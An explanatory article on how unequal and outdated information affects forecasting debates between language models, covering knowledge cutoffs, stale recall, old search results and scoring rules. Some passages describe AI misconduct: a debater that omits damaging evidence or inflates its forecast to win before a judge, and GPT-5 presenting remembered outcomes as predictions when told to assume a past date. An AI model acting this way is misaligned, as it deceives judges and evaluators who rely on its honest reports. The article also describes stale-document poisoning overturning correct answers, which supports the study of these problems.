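# Information asymmetry and stale knowledge in forecasting debates between language models

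## What happens when two models with unequal information debate a forecast

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, and the model then writes text in reply to prompts. Its reply can be a probability. If a user asks whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month, the model can answer "30%", and a researcher can later check that answer against what happened. In a forecasting debate, two models answer the same question and exchange some of their numbers, reasons or sources. They may then revise their forecasts or argue in front of a judge.

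Two models debating a forecast seldom have the same information. One may have a later training cutoff or web search results that are months newer. Newer evidence is clearly an advantage, but the model without it may reason better, and it is much less clear which advantage matters more once the two start exchanging arguments.

### How a language model arrives at a probability

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. The model has no information about later events unless someone puts it into the prompt. Its staleness is the time between the newest information it holds and the moment of the question. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched in July 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a launch summary from DeepLearning.AI. So on launch day, without a search tool, the model's newest information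 was about two months old and did not include its own test results.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made up only of questions that are still open, tests several ways of getting a probability from a language model. The simplest prompt requests only a number, while another lays out a procedure for reasoning in writing first. With either prompt, the model can draw only on its training text. One of the benchmark's questions is whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's count. The training text can give a fair idea of how much such counts vary, but it doesn't include this month's count.

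Search fills that gap. In the version Karger and colleagues used, a model writes queries for a news service, discards the irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and the summaries go into the prompt with the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a newer system from the company Cassi AI. It splits the question into sub-questions, filters what it retrieves for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. A further model then reads their reasoning and produces the final number. A search snapshot is a set of search results fixed at one date. Two copies of one model with snapshots from different months may well give different forecasts, even though they are equally skilled.

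In that same post, the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several of the best of these systems from superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison relies on extrapolation, since the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Wilson (2026) reports a more direct contest, on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The leading systems are usually specialised. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them, though that is one commentator's estimate.

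### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score of a forecast is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A model that gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its table, after adjusting for the difficulty of each forecaster's questions.

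Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 70% forecast has a log loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. Log loss and the Brier score mostly agree about which forecasts are good, but they differ when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98. At 99.9% it is 0.998, which is only slightly worse, because a Brier score can't exceed 1. Log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9 over the same step and has no upper limit.

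Both rules are strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster's real probability is p and it reports f, its expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

and the last term does not depend on f, so the minimum is at f = p. With p at 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and an exaggerated 90% has 0.25. A debater that inflates its number to sound convincing therefore pays for it, provided that researchers grade the number and not the argument.

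### An example: the 50% mark on ARC-AGI-3

From here on, a recurring example is an invented debate about whether any model will exceed 50% on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness by 31 December 2026. The scores used in it are real.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based puzzle games, in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish without having seen them before. A level's score is the human action count divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs 100 actions where a good human needs 10 earns 1% for that level. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count more than early ones, and the total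 is the average over all games. To reach 50%, a model that finished every level would still have to stay within about 1.4 times the human count throughout.

The harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes two. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, with features that the model's developer designed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which is why the question has to name one. (The label is a slight anachronism. In April the Foundation wrote that its official scores used no harness at all, and "Standard harness"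 came later, for what looks like the same minimal set-up.)

The debater with older data has a search snapshot from the end of April 2026. The best official ARC-AGI-3 score in it is 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. April's new models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's 1 May post *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. This debater forecasts 5%.

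The debater with newer data has a snapshot from the end of July. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record of 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored nearly four times as much, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the exact score as 30.16% on 24 July. The debater with older data is therefore missing two records, the second of which is about sixty times the best score in its data.

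GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came on 3 September, and the answer to the question was yes. Even a debater with a September snapshot could easily have picked up the wrong comparison, though. The widely shared one was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison too. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

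The event happened, so the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 and a log loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.00, compared with 0.25 and 0.69 for a 50% forecast. One outcome can't show whether 5% was a bad forecast in April, since events that deserve a 5% forecast happen one time in twenty. But the April evidence did contain hints that the event was more likely. In *ARC-AGI-3* the Foundation recounts that its first benchmark stayed hard for models from 2019 to 2024, until they learned to reason at length before answering. The Foundation also expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside the models themselves. A better forecaster with the same April snapshot might reasonably have said 15% or 20%.

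The section on what one model learns from another shows how to calculate how far the party with older data should move when it sees the July figure. The calculation is easiest in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. A probability of 5% is −2.94 in log odds, and 50% is 0. A party that moves in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants is under-updating. Since the answer is already known, a researcher who ran this debate would be pastcasting, which means testing forecasters on resolved events while withholding all information from after a set date.

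### Deliberation and judged debate

In a deliberation, models see each other's forecasts, usually with written rationales, and may revise their own forecasts. There is no judge. Karger and colleagues ran a similar exercise with human forecasters over nine days. They gave 39 superforecasters twenty questions each to answer alone, then about halfway through let them read one another's forecasts and rationales and discuss the questions. Because a deliberation ends in revised forecasts, a researcher can score each party before and after to see whose accuracy improved.

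In a judged debate, debaters argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. For example, one model might argue that some system will pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year and the other that none will, regardless of the probability each would give on its own. Researchers then grade the judge's decision, and the debaters may never state their own forecasts.

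The format affects whether the newer evidence is shared. In a deliberation that rewards accuracy, the model with newer data has a strong incentive to mention Opus 5's 30.16%. If the same model has to argue for "no" in a judged debate, that figure is the most damaging fact it has, and its best move may be to leave it out. A judge without a search tool would then decide on April's evidence, because the opponent has only the April snapshot. Requiring both sides to disclose their sources, or letting the judge search, would fix this, but applying a finding from one format to the other would still need justification.

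### Information asymmetry and capability

Information asymmetry is a difference in the evidence that two parties hold, regardless of how capable each is. It is easy to confuse with a difference in capability because newer models tend to be more capable and to have later cutoffs, so in everyday use the stronger (more capable) model is often also the better informed one. Anyone can separate the two differences by giving last April's search results to this month's best model, or today's results to an old one.

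| | Newer data (July snapshot) | Older data (April snapshot) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger model** | Has the 30.16% and reasons well about what it implies | Reasons well, but from a best score of 0.50% |
| **Weaker model** | Has the 30.16% but may misjudge what it implies | Reasons less well, and from a best score of 0.50% |

Two debaters can differ in capability, in the date of their data snapshot, or in both. If a stronger model with July's data beats a weaker one with April's, it is unclear whether it won because of better evidence or greater skill. Debates between two copies of one model with different snapshots isolate the effect of evidence, and debates between two different models with the same snapshot come close to isolating the effect of capability. The hard case is a weaker model with July's data against a stronger one with April's, because the better reasoner should defer to the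 weaker one on the facts.

The 2024 results of Karger and colleagues include a fairly clean measure of the effect of evidence alone. On questions from prediction markets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.133 when it worked from the question and its training, and 0.107 when the same prompt also included the human crowd's current forecast. The model was the same, so the extra evidence accounts for the gap. More evidence did not always help. Adding recent news articles to the crowd forecast worsened the score to 0.112, and they found no gain from news across the benchmark, though these were 2024 models with a 2024 retrieval system. GPT-4o scored 0.113 with the same prompt and crowd forecast. The 0.006 gap between the two models is closer to a measure of capability, but they may have different training cutoffs, so it could partly reflect a difference in knowledge.

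A model with better information can also be mistaken for a more capable one. GPT-4.5 led all models on market questions in autumn 2025, ahead of several newer ones, and Bastani and colleagues found that it did so mostly by copying the market's own forecast, which was in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly in 26 of 122 cases. The market forecasts were typically ten days old by the deadline, so a model that looked up the current one could have done better still. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, extended the check to the whole ForecastBench table. As of 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than the market price in their prompts, and none had beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants tested. If GPT-4.5 had debated a more capable model that had no access to the price, GPT-4.5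 would probably have given the better forecasts on those questions, and a reader of the transcript could easily have thought it was the more capable model.

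## How a model's information goes out of date

In the ARC-AGI-3 example, the debater with the April snapshot has everything up to the end of April and nothing later. A real model's knowledge rarely ends so cleanly. Its training data usually thins out well before the stated cutoff, and some of the facts in it have changed since. A search tool can help with both problems, but it may return old pages.

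### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of its newest training text, but it doesn't indicate how much of the training text comes from the months just before that date. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data of a model with a June cutoff may contain thousands of articles about last year's election and only a handful about something that happened in May. The effective cutoff is the date after which a model's measured knowledge of a given kind of fact falls to chance. It can be much earlier than the stated cutoff and can differ between kinds of fact.

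The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024). In *Dated Data*, they defined it a little differently, as the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average log loss per token (a word or part of a word), so it is low when the model predicts a text well. If a model's perplexity is lowest on the versions from March 2020, its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is March 2020.

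Three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajamas was trained on data that included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019. Most of its training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 still picks up many old copies of Wikipedia articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but Cheng and colleagues found that the software missed even copies that differed only in white space. As a result, the data often contained several copies of the old versions and usually only one of the 2023 version.

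For New York Times articles, however, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones, probably because an article rarely has older versions. But the facts forecasters need most, such as the current record or office-holder, tend to be on pages that people keep revising.

Perplexity requires access to a model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used questions instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then picked out by hand 1,713 whose answers should have been unpredictable beforehand. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also grades the tested models' answers, from 0 to 2, against a reference answer. With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT finds the dates at which the average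 shifts, and a sharp drop marks a probable boundary of the training data. These are five of the results:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Detected breaks | Score before first break | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
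| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

The developer's stated cutoff date is fairly accurate for Grok-4 but ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace measuring it. The answers were September 2021 for GPT-OSS-120B and autumn 2023 for Grok-4.

The two Gemma models have the same stated cutoff, but the smaller one's last break comes four months earlier. A boundary measured by asking questions therefore seems to depend on the model's capability as well as the age of its training data, since a small model retains less of what it saw only a few times. The smaller model also rarely declines to answer, so most of its wrong answers about recent events look like ordinary answers.

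Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial breaks like the first come from separate training stages, with a large initial stage that ended in early 2023 and lighter updates on newer text after it. That may be part of the explanation, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and it would be odd for nine developers to end a training stage in the same week. The questions may get harder at that point, or the web may have changed. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) mentions that websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT's release, as a possible reason for thin coverage of recent years. The final breaks are more convincing evidence of a training cutoff because they differ between models and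 are much steeper.

### Facts that changed after training

Even a model with perfect coverage up to its cutoff would go out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied simple changes in which a post or a property passes from one holder to the next. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners from Wikidata, with the dates of each holder's tenure. They used these facts to write 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026, and asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters all of them.

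Elbadry and colleagues looked at questions about who holds a position, where the correct person took over after the model's cutoff, and sorted the wrong answers into categories. Stale recall means naming someone who had left before the cutoff. For example, Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. An obsolete-current answer names the person who held the position at the cutoff, as when the same model named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. A confabulation names someone Wikidata does not list as ever holding the position.

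| Model | Cutoff | Stale recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

About 72% of these errors are confabulations, so when a fact had changed, the models usually made up a name and only sometimes repeated an old one. Outdated information can't be the only cause, because the models also did badly on facts that had not changed. Depending on the model, 46% to 76% of all 3,511 answers were wrong in some other way about a holder who took over before the cutoff. These are small models, and many of the facts are obscure.

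Of the two Gemma models, which have the same cutoff, the larger named a real earlier holder in 48% of its errors on changed facts and the smaller in 27%. When a more capable model is wrong about a changed fact, it may thus be more likely to give an answer that used to be true. Size isn't the only factor, since the figure for Qwen, with 7 billion parameters and the same cutoff, was only 14%. In a debate, an outdated answer would be the better kind of error, because an opponent who knows that Wolf left office in January 2023 can correct it with that date.

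A model's low confidence is a poor warning sign of stale recall. Elbadry and colleagues found that in 31% of stale recalls, the model was more confident than it was for the median correct answer. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and measures based on the model's confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

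Their own detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations with weights learned from labelled examples. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, on facts that were not in the probe's training set. A first version scored 0.94 or more on every model, but a probe can achieve part of that score by using the year in the question, because only questions about years after the cutoff can have a changed answer. The lower scores come from questions about those later years only.

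As a further check, the researchers gave identical questions to pairs of models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a change. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This result is not decisive, because each model has its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. A probe that had only learned which dates come later might do well on some of these questions.

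Even if the probe detects what it seems to, the models make little use of the signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a closely related direction from the activations of four models, between 0% and 9% of the answers changed. A debate opponent who sees only text can't use the signal either, and it isn't yet known whether the method works on frontier models.

### Old pages in search results

A search tool can supply current facts, but it can also miss them. A search engine has to visit and index a page before it can return it, so a figure published this morning may be missing. Snippets often have no date, and older pages have had more time to collect links that raise their ranking. The query itself can also be outdated. A model whose information ends in April might search for "Claude Opus 4.6 ARC-AGI-3 record" and get a page of results from April that were accurate when published but don't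 mention Opus 5.

Measurements of indexing delay and outdated queries are hard to find, but there is much better evidence on what happens once an old page is in the prompt. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then built a mock search engine containing both the old and the new versions. The ranking favoured recent pages, each page showed when it was last modified, and the prompt gave the current date and an instruction to prioritise the newest information. Even with this help, an outdated passage next to a correct one cut performance by at least 20%.

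The models scored lower with only the outdated passage than with no relevant passage. This was partly because a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1, and models with no relevant passage tended to answer "I don't know".

Most of those facts had changed after the models' cutoffs, so the models had little information that contradicted the old page. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied a more worrying case, in which a model answers correctly unaided but gets the answer wrong after reading an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. A single outdated document, labelled with its year, overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these rates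 to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, even a strong model, GPT-5.5, got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong after answering them correctly on its own.

Even capable models seldom work out from ordinary dates that guidance has expired. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models' answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47, while smaller models improved only modestly.

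Forecasters are rarely told when information has gone out of date. An April article that gives 0.50% as the best ARC-AGI-3 score carries no note that the record has since been broken. To learn that, the model has to find a later page, which was the original difficulty. Ranking results partly by recency helps a little. In tests with one current and two outdated documents, it reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain became small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. The result for missing dates is the closest evidence here on undated snippets.

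These experiments use facts with one right answer, so they probably overstate how much outdated information harms a forecast. April's best score is still evidence about December, though weaker evidence than July's, and the harm comes from treating it as current.

### How much accuracy a forecaster loses

Dai and colleagues generated 31,510 questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024 and had models answer them without search. Average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, which is close to chance. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

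Part of that period falls before the models' cutoffs, when a model may answer correctly from memory rather than by forecasting. If missing information causes the decline, accuracy should fall faster after the cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 18.5% a year after its cutoff, compared with 4.2% before, but its accuracy on true/false questions fell more slowly after the cutoff. Across five models with known cutoffs and two types of question, the decline was faster after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons, which is weak evidence that accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff.

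Missing information does not seem to explain the whole decline. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article each question was generated from, accuracy approached 90% but still declined over the years for most models. They suspect that the models' internal representations of language are out of date. Alternatively, the generated questions may have become harder, which would also help explain why every model's decline steepened around September 2021, whatever its cutoff.

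A newer experiment found no drop in accuracy. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.196 to 0.220 on questions resolved by the end of 2024, and slightly better ones of 0.183 to 0.192 on questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards.

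There are two problems with reading this as evidence that age is harmless. First, Li and colleagues count the later questions as falling after every Claude model's cutoff, but their table lists cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four. Only Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, gives a clean comparison. Second, the later questions were probably easier. Two Qwen models with cutoffs in October 2023, for which nearly all the later set and much of the earlier one should have been new, improved by 0.021 and 0.030, about the same as Opus 4.1's 0.028.

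Even with that correction, Opus 4.1 did not do clearly worse on events after its cutoff. Its score of 0.211 on earlier events suggests that it had memorised few of the outcomes, so it may have had little advantage to lose. The averages could also hide a slow decline, because Li and colleagues did not break the scores down by time since the cutoff. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) does give monthly figures, in which accuracy and Brier scores get gradually worse from May to August 2025. The paper attributes this to events further ahead being harder to forecast, though the later months also had fewer questions.

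*AIA Forecaster* (2025) has some of the clearest figures on the effect of search, because it compares the same forecasting system with and without it. On ForecastBench questions without market prices in the prompt, the Brier score was 0.116 with no search and 0.085 with agentic search, in which the model decides what to look up as it goes. Simpler search did only modestly better than none, which is consistent with 2024 work in which Karger and colleagues found no gain from news. Adding the market price without search closed about 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search, presumably because traders had already read the news.

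The improvement of 0.031 comes from a difference in evidence, not in capability, provided that the search returned no articles from after the forecast date. But it doesn't show what share of the accuracy lost with age is restored by search, since a model with a brand-new cutoff would probably gain from search too. Dai and colleagues came closer to measuring that share by limiting search to articles published before a set date and then moving the date. Mixtral 8x7B became more accurate as the limit moved later, and its accuracy dropped immediately after each limit. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with search than without when the limit was earlier than its own training cutoff. The long decline persisted under every limit, although the search was only a keyword match that returned five articles.

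Models with search also seem to fall behind the market in the last hours before an event. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the models' Brier scores generally improved as the outcome approached, but market prices improved faster and overtook models that had been ahead earlier. *TimeSeek* (2026) found a similar pattern for ten models with web search. Four beat the market price soon after a market opened, but just before it closed all ten did worse, with Brier scores more than 1.7 times the market's. These are point estimates without confidence intervals, and a market is harder to beat near its close, so the models' forecasts need not have got worse. It is unclear how much of the gap arises because the search tool misses the newest pages, and how much because the model finds the news but adjusts its forecast too little.

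## Can a model tell how old its information is?

Suppose the ARC-AGI-3 debate takes place on 31 July 2026. To judge how far to trust its 0.50% figure, the debater with the April snapshot has to take into account that its evidence stops at the end of April, that today is 31 July, and that the best score on a new benchmark may be beaten within three months. A model can get one of these right and another wrong. It may give its cutoff correctly but answer as though that were today's date, or it may get both dates right and still quote the old record as current.

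### Where the model's knowledge ends

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know. Their benchmark, FinDendro, is for people who test trading strategies on past data. A model that remembers the prices it is supposed to predict will seem better at forecasting than it is, and pastcasting has the same problem.

FinDendro has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly values of economic series such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Each fact yields four prompts:

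- A value question, such as what US headline inflation was in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- A "recall" question that lists every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a best guess.
- A "predict" question with the same paired options, which asks the model to predict the value.
- The "predict" question again, with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as on that date.

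The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough idea of the level isn't enough to choose between them. A model could still get 47% of the numerical facts right by picking the value closest to last month's, so Qian and colleagues left the facts this works for out of the knowledge score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. That leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

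| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The headline comparison for GPT-5, 76% answered correctly against 38% claimed as known, overstates the gap somewhat. The 76% covers only the controlled facts, while the 38% covers all 2,226. The paper's figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it either knows a fact or guesses at the 27% rate, it knows about 67% of the controlled facts, which is still much more than the 45% it claimed to know.

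Part of the remaining gap between what the models claimed to know and what they got right may come from the meaning of "know". GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's closing price in January 2021, then picked the right figure, $55.51, from four options. Recognising a price in a list is easier than recalling it unaided, and a person who could only recognise it might also say they didn't know it. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. Claims and accuracy were much closer in all four of the larger models for Federal Reserve decisions, which newspapers report in words and repeat for months.

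The smaller Qwen models had the opposite problem, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but doing little better than chance. This seems to reflect capability more than age, since Qwen3.5-9B is the most recently released of the six models. In a debate, it would make the weaker model more confident than its opponent about figures it doesn't have.

Qian and colleagues estimated where each model's knowledge ends by setting a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. They placed the end at the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above that threshold. They placed the end of the knowledge a model claims to have at the point where its share of "I know" answers dropped below half its 2015–2020 level.

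| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 does well here. It under-reports its knowledge, but it stops claiming knowledge at about the right date, and it claimed to know almost none of the 231 controlled facts from after its boundary. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy is close to chance after mid-2021, yet it claims knowledge up to early 2023, and it claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts from after its boundary. Lowering the threshold from halfway to a third of the way above chance leaves Llama's gap at six or seven quarters but widens GPT-4o's from one quarter to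 six, so GPT-4o's row deserves less weight.

These are precise financial figures, and a given month's exchange rate appears in far fewer documents than an election result does. Llama-3.3-70B's effective cutoff is mid-2021 for monthly statistics, but it may be much later for other kinds of fact. The model probably has a good deal of information about the wars, elections and products of 2022.

When asked directly, the models gave more accurate cutoffs than one might expect, but a model may be copying the date from its prompt. A chat template is the code that wraps each message before the model receives it, and Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, note that the templates of two smaller Llama models state the knowledge cutoff. If Llama-3.3-70B's template does the same, the model's answer of December 2023 is not evidence that it can identify its cutoff without being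 told. When the prompt doesn't supply the date, models often place the cutoff too early, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it gave Pęzik and colleagues a date of April 2024, eight months before its last measured break. A likely reason is that training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff.

Developers have started to acknowledge that thin coverage. Anthropic publishes two dates for a model, the end of its training data and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", through which its knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is January 2025. The earlier date is usually safer for a forecaster to use.

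A debater's "I don't know" is weak evidence that a fact is too recent for it. GPT-5 said it didn't know 46% of the controlled facts from before its boundary and almost 100% of those from after it, so that answer multiplies the odds that a fact is recent by only about 2.2 (1/0.46). When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact from before the boundary, it still got the fact right 75% of the time, so it's worth asking a debater for its best guess even after it says it doesn't know. GPT-5's claims to know a fact are much stronger evidence of the fact's age, because it made almost none about facts from after the boundary.

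In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer hard, mostly undated exam questions and then say whether they thought they knew how to solve them. More advanced models tended to do better on the whole benchmark, but most scored well below people on the group of self-awareness tasks that includes this one. A model that misjudges which exam questions it can solve will probably not be much better at judging which months it has information about.

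FinDendro's last prompt matters most for anyone who wants to run a debate between unequally informed models. The easiest way to create the party with older data is to tell a current model that today is some past date. When Qian and colleagues did this to GPT-5, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The model mostly stopped claiming to know outcomes, as instructed, but it kept using what it knew. On facts from before its boundary, GPT-5 presented 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right, compared with 39% of its answers on later facts. A debate staged this way would therefore have two well-informed parties, one of which would present its knowledge as prediction.

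Models trained only on text from before a fixed date would avoid this. But the ones Qian and colleagues tested have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. For now, a researcher would do better to choose questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs and vary only the search snapshots.

### What today's date is

Even a model that knows its cutoff exactly needs today's date to work out how old its information is. Zahran and colleagues found that the templates of many open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, insert the current date ahead of the user's message. The IBM and Mistral templates do this only if the developer doesn't supply a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A researcher who writes a system prompt for each debater could therefore remove the date without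 noticing.

The date inserted in the prompt affects answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. Zahran and colleagues ran six models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following tests, and changed only the date. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the switching is therefore probably noise from a slightly different prompt rather than reasoning about time. None of the eleven evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. In a debate experiment with a few dozen questions, this noise could easily be mistaken for an effect of the opponent's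 arguments. The remedy is to set the date by hand and record it.

A date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model reasons from it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense and direct questions to measure which year models treat as current.

For the first, they gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. They repeated this with other years and took the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" had a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". In 13 base models, which had not yet been trained for conversation, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, described in the previous section, was off by 2.71 years.

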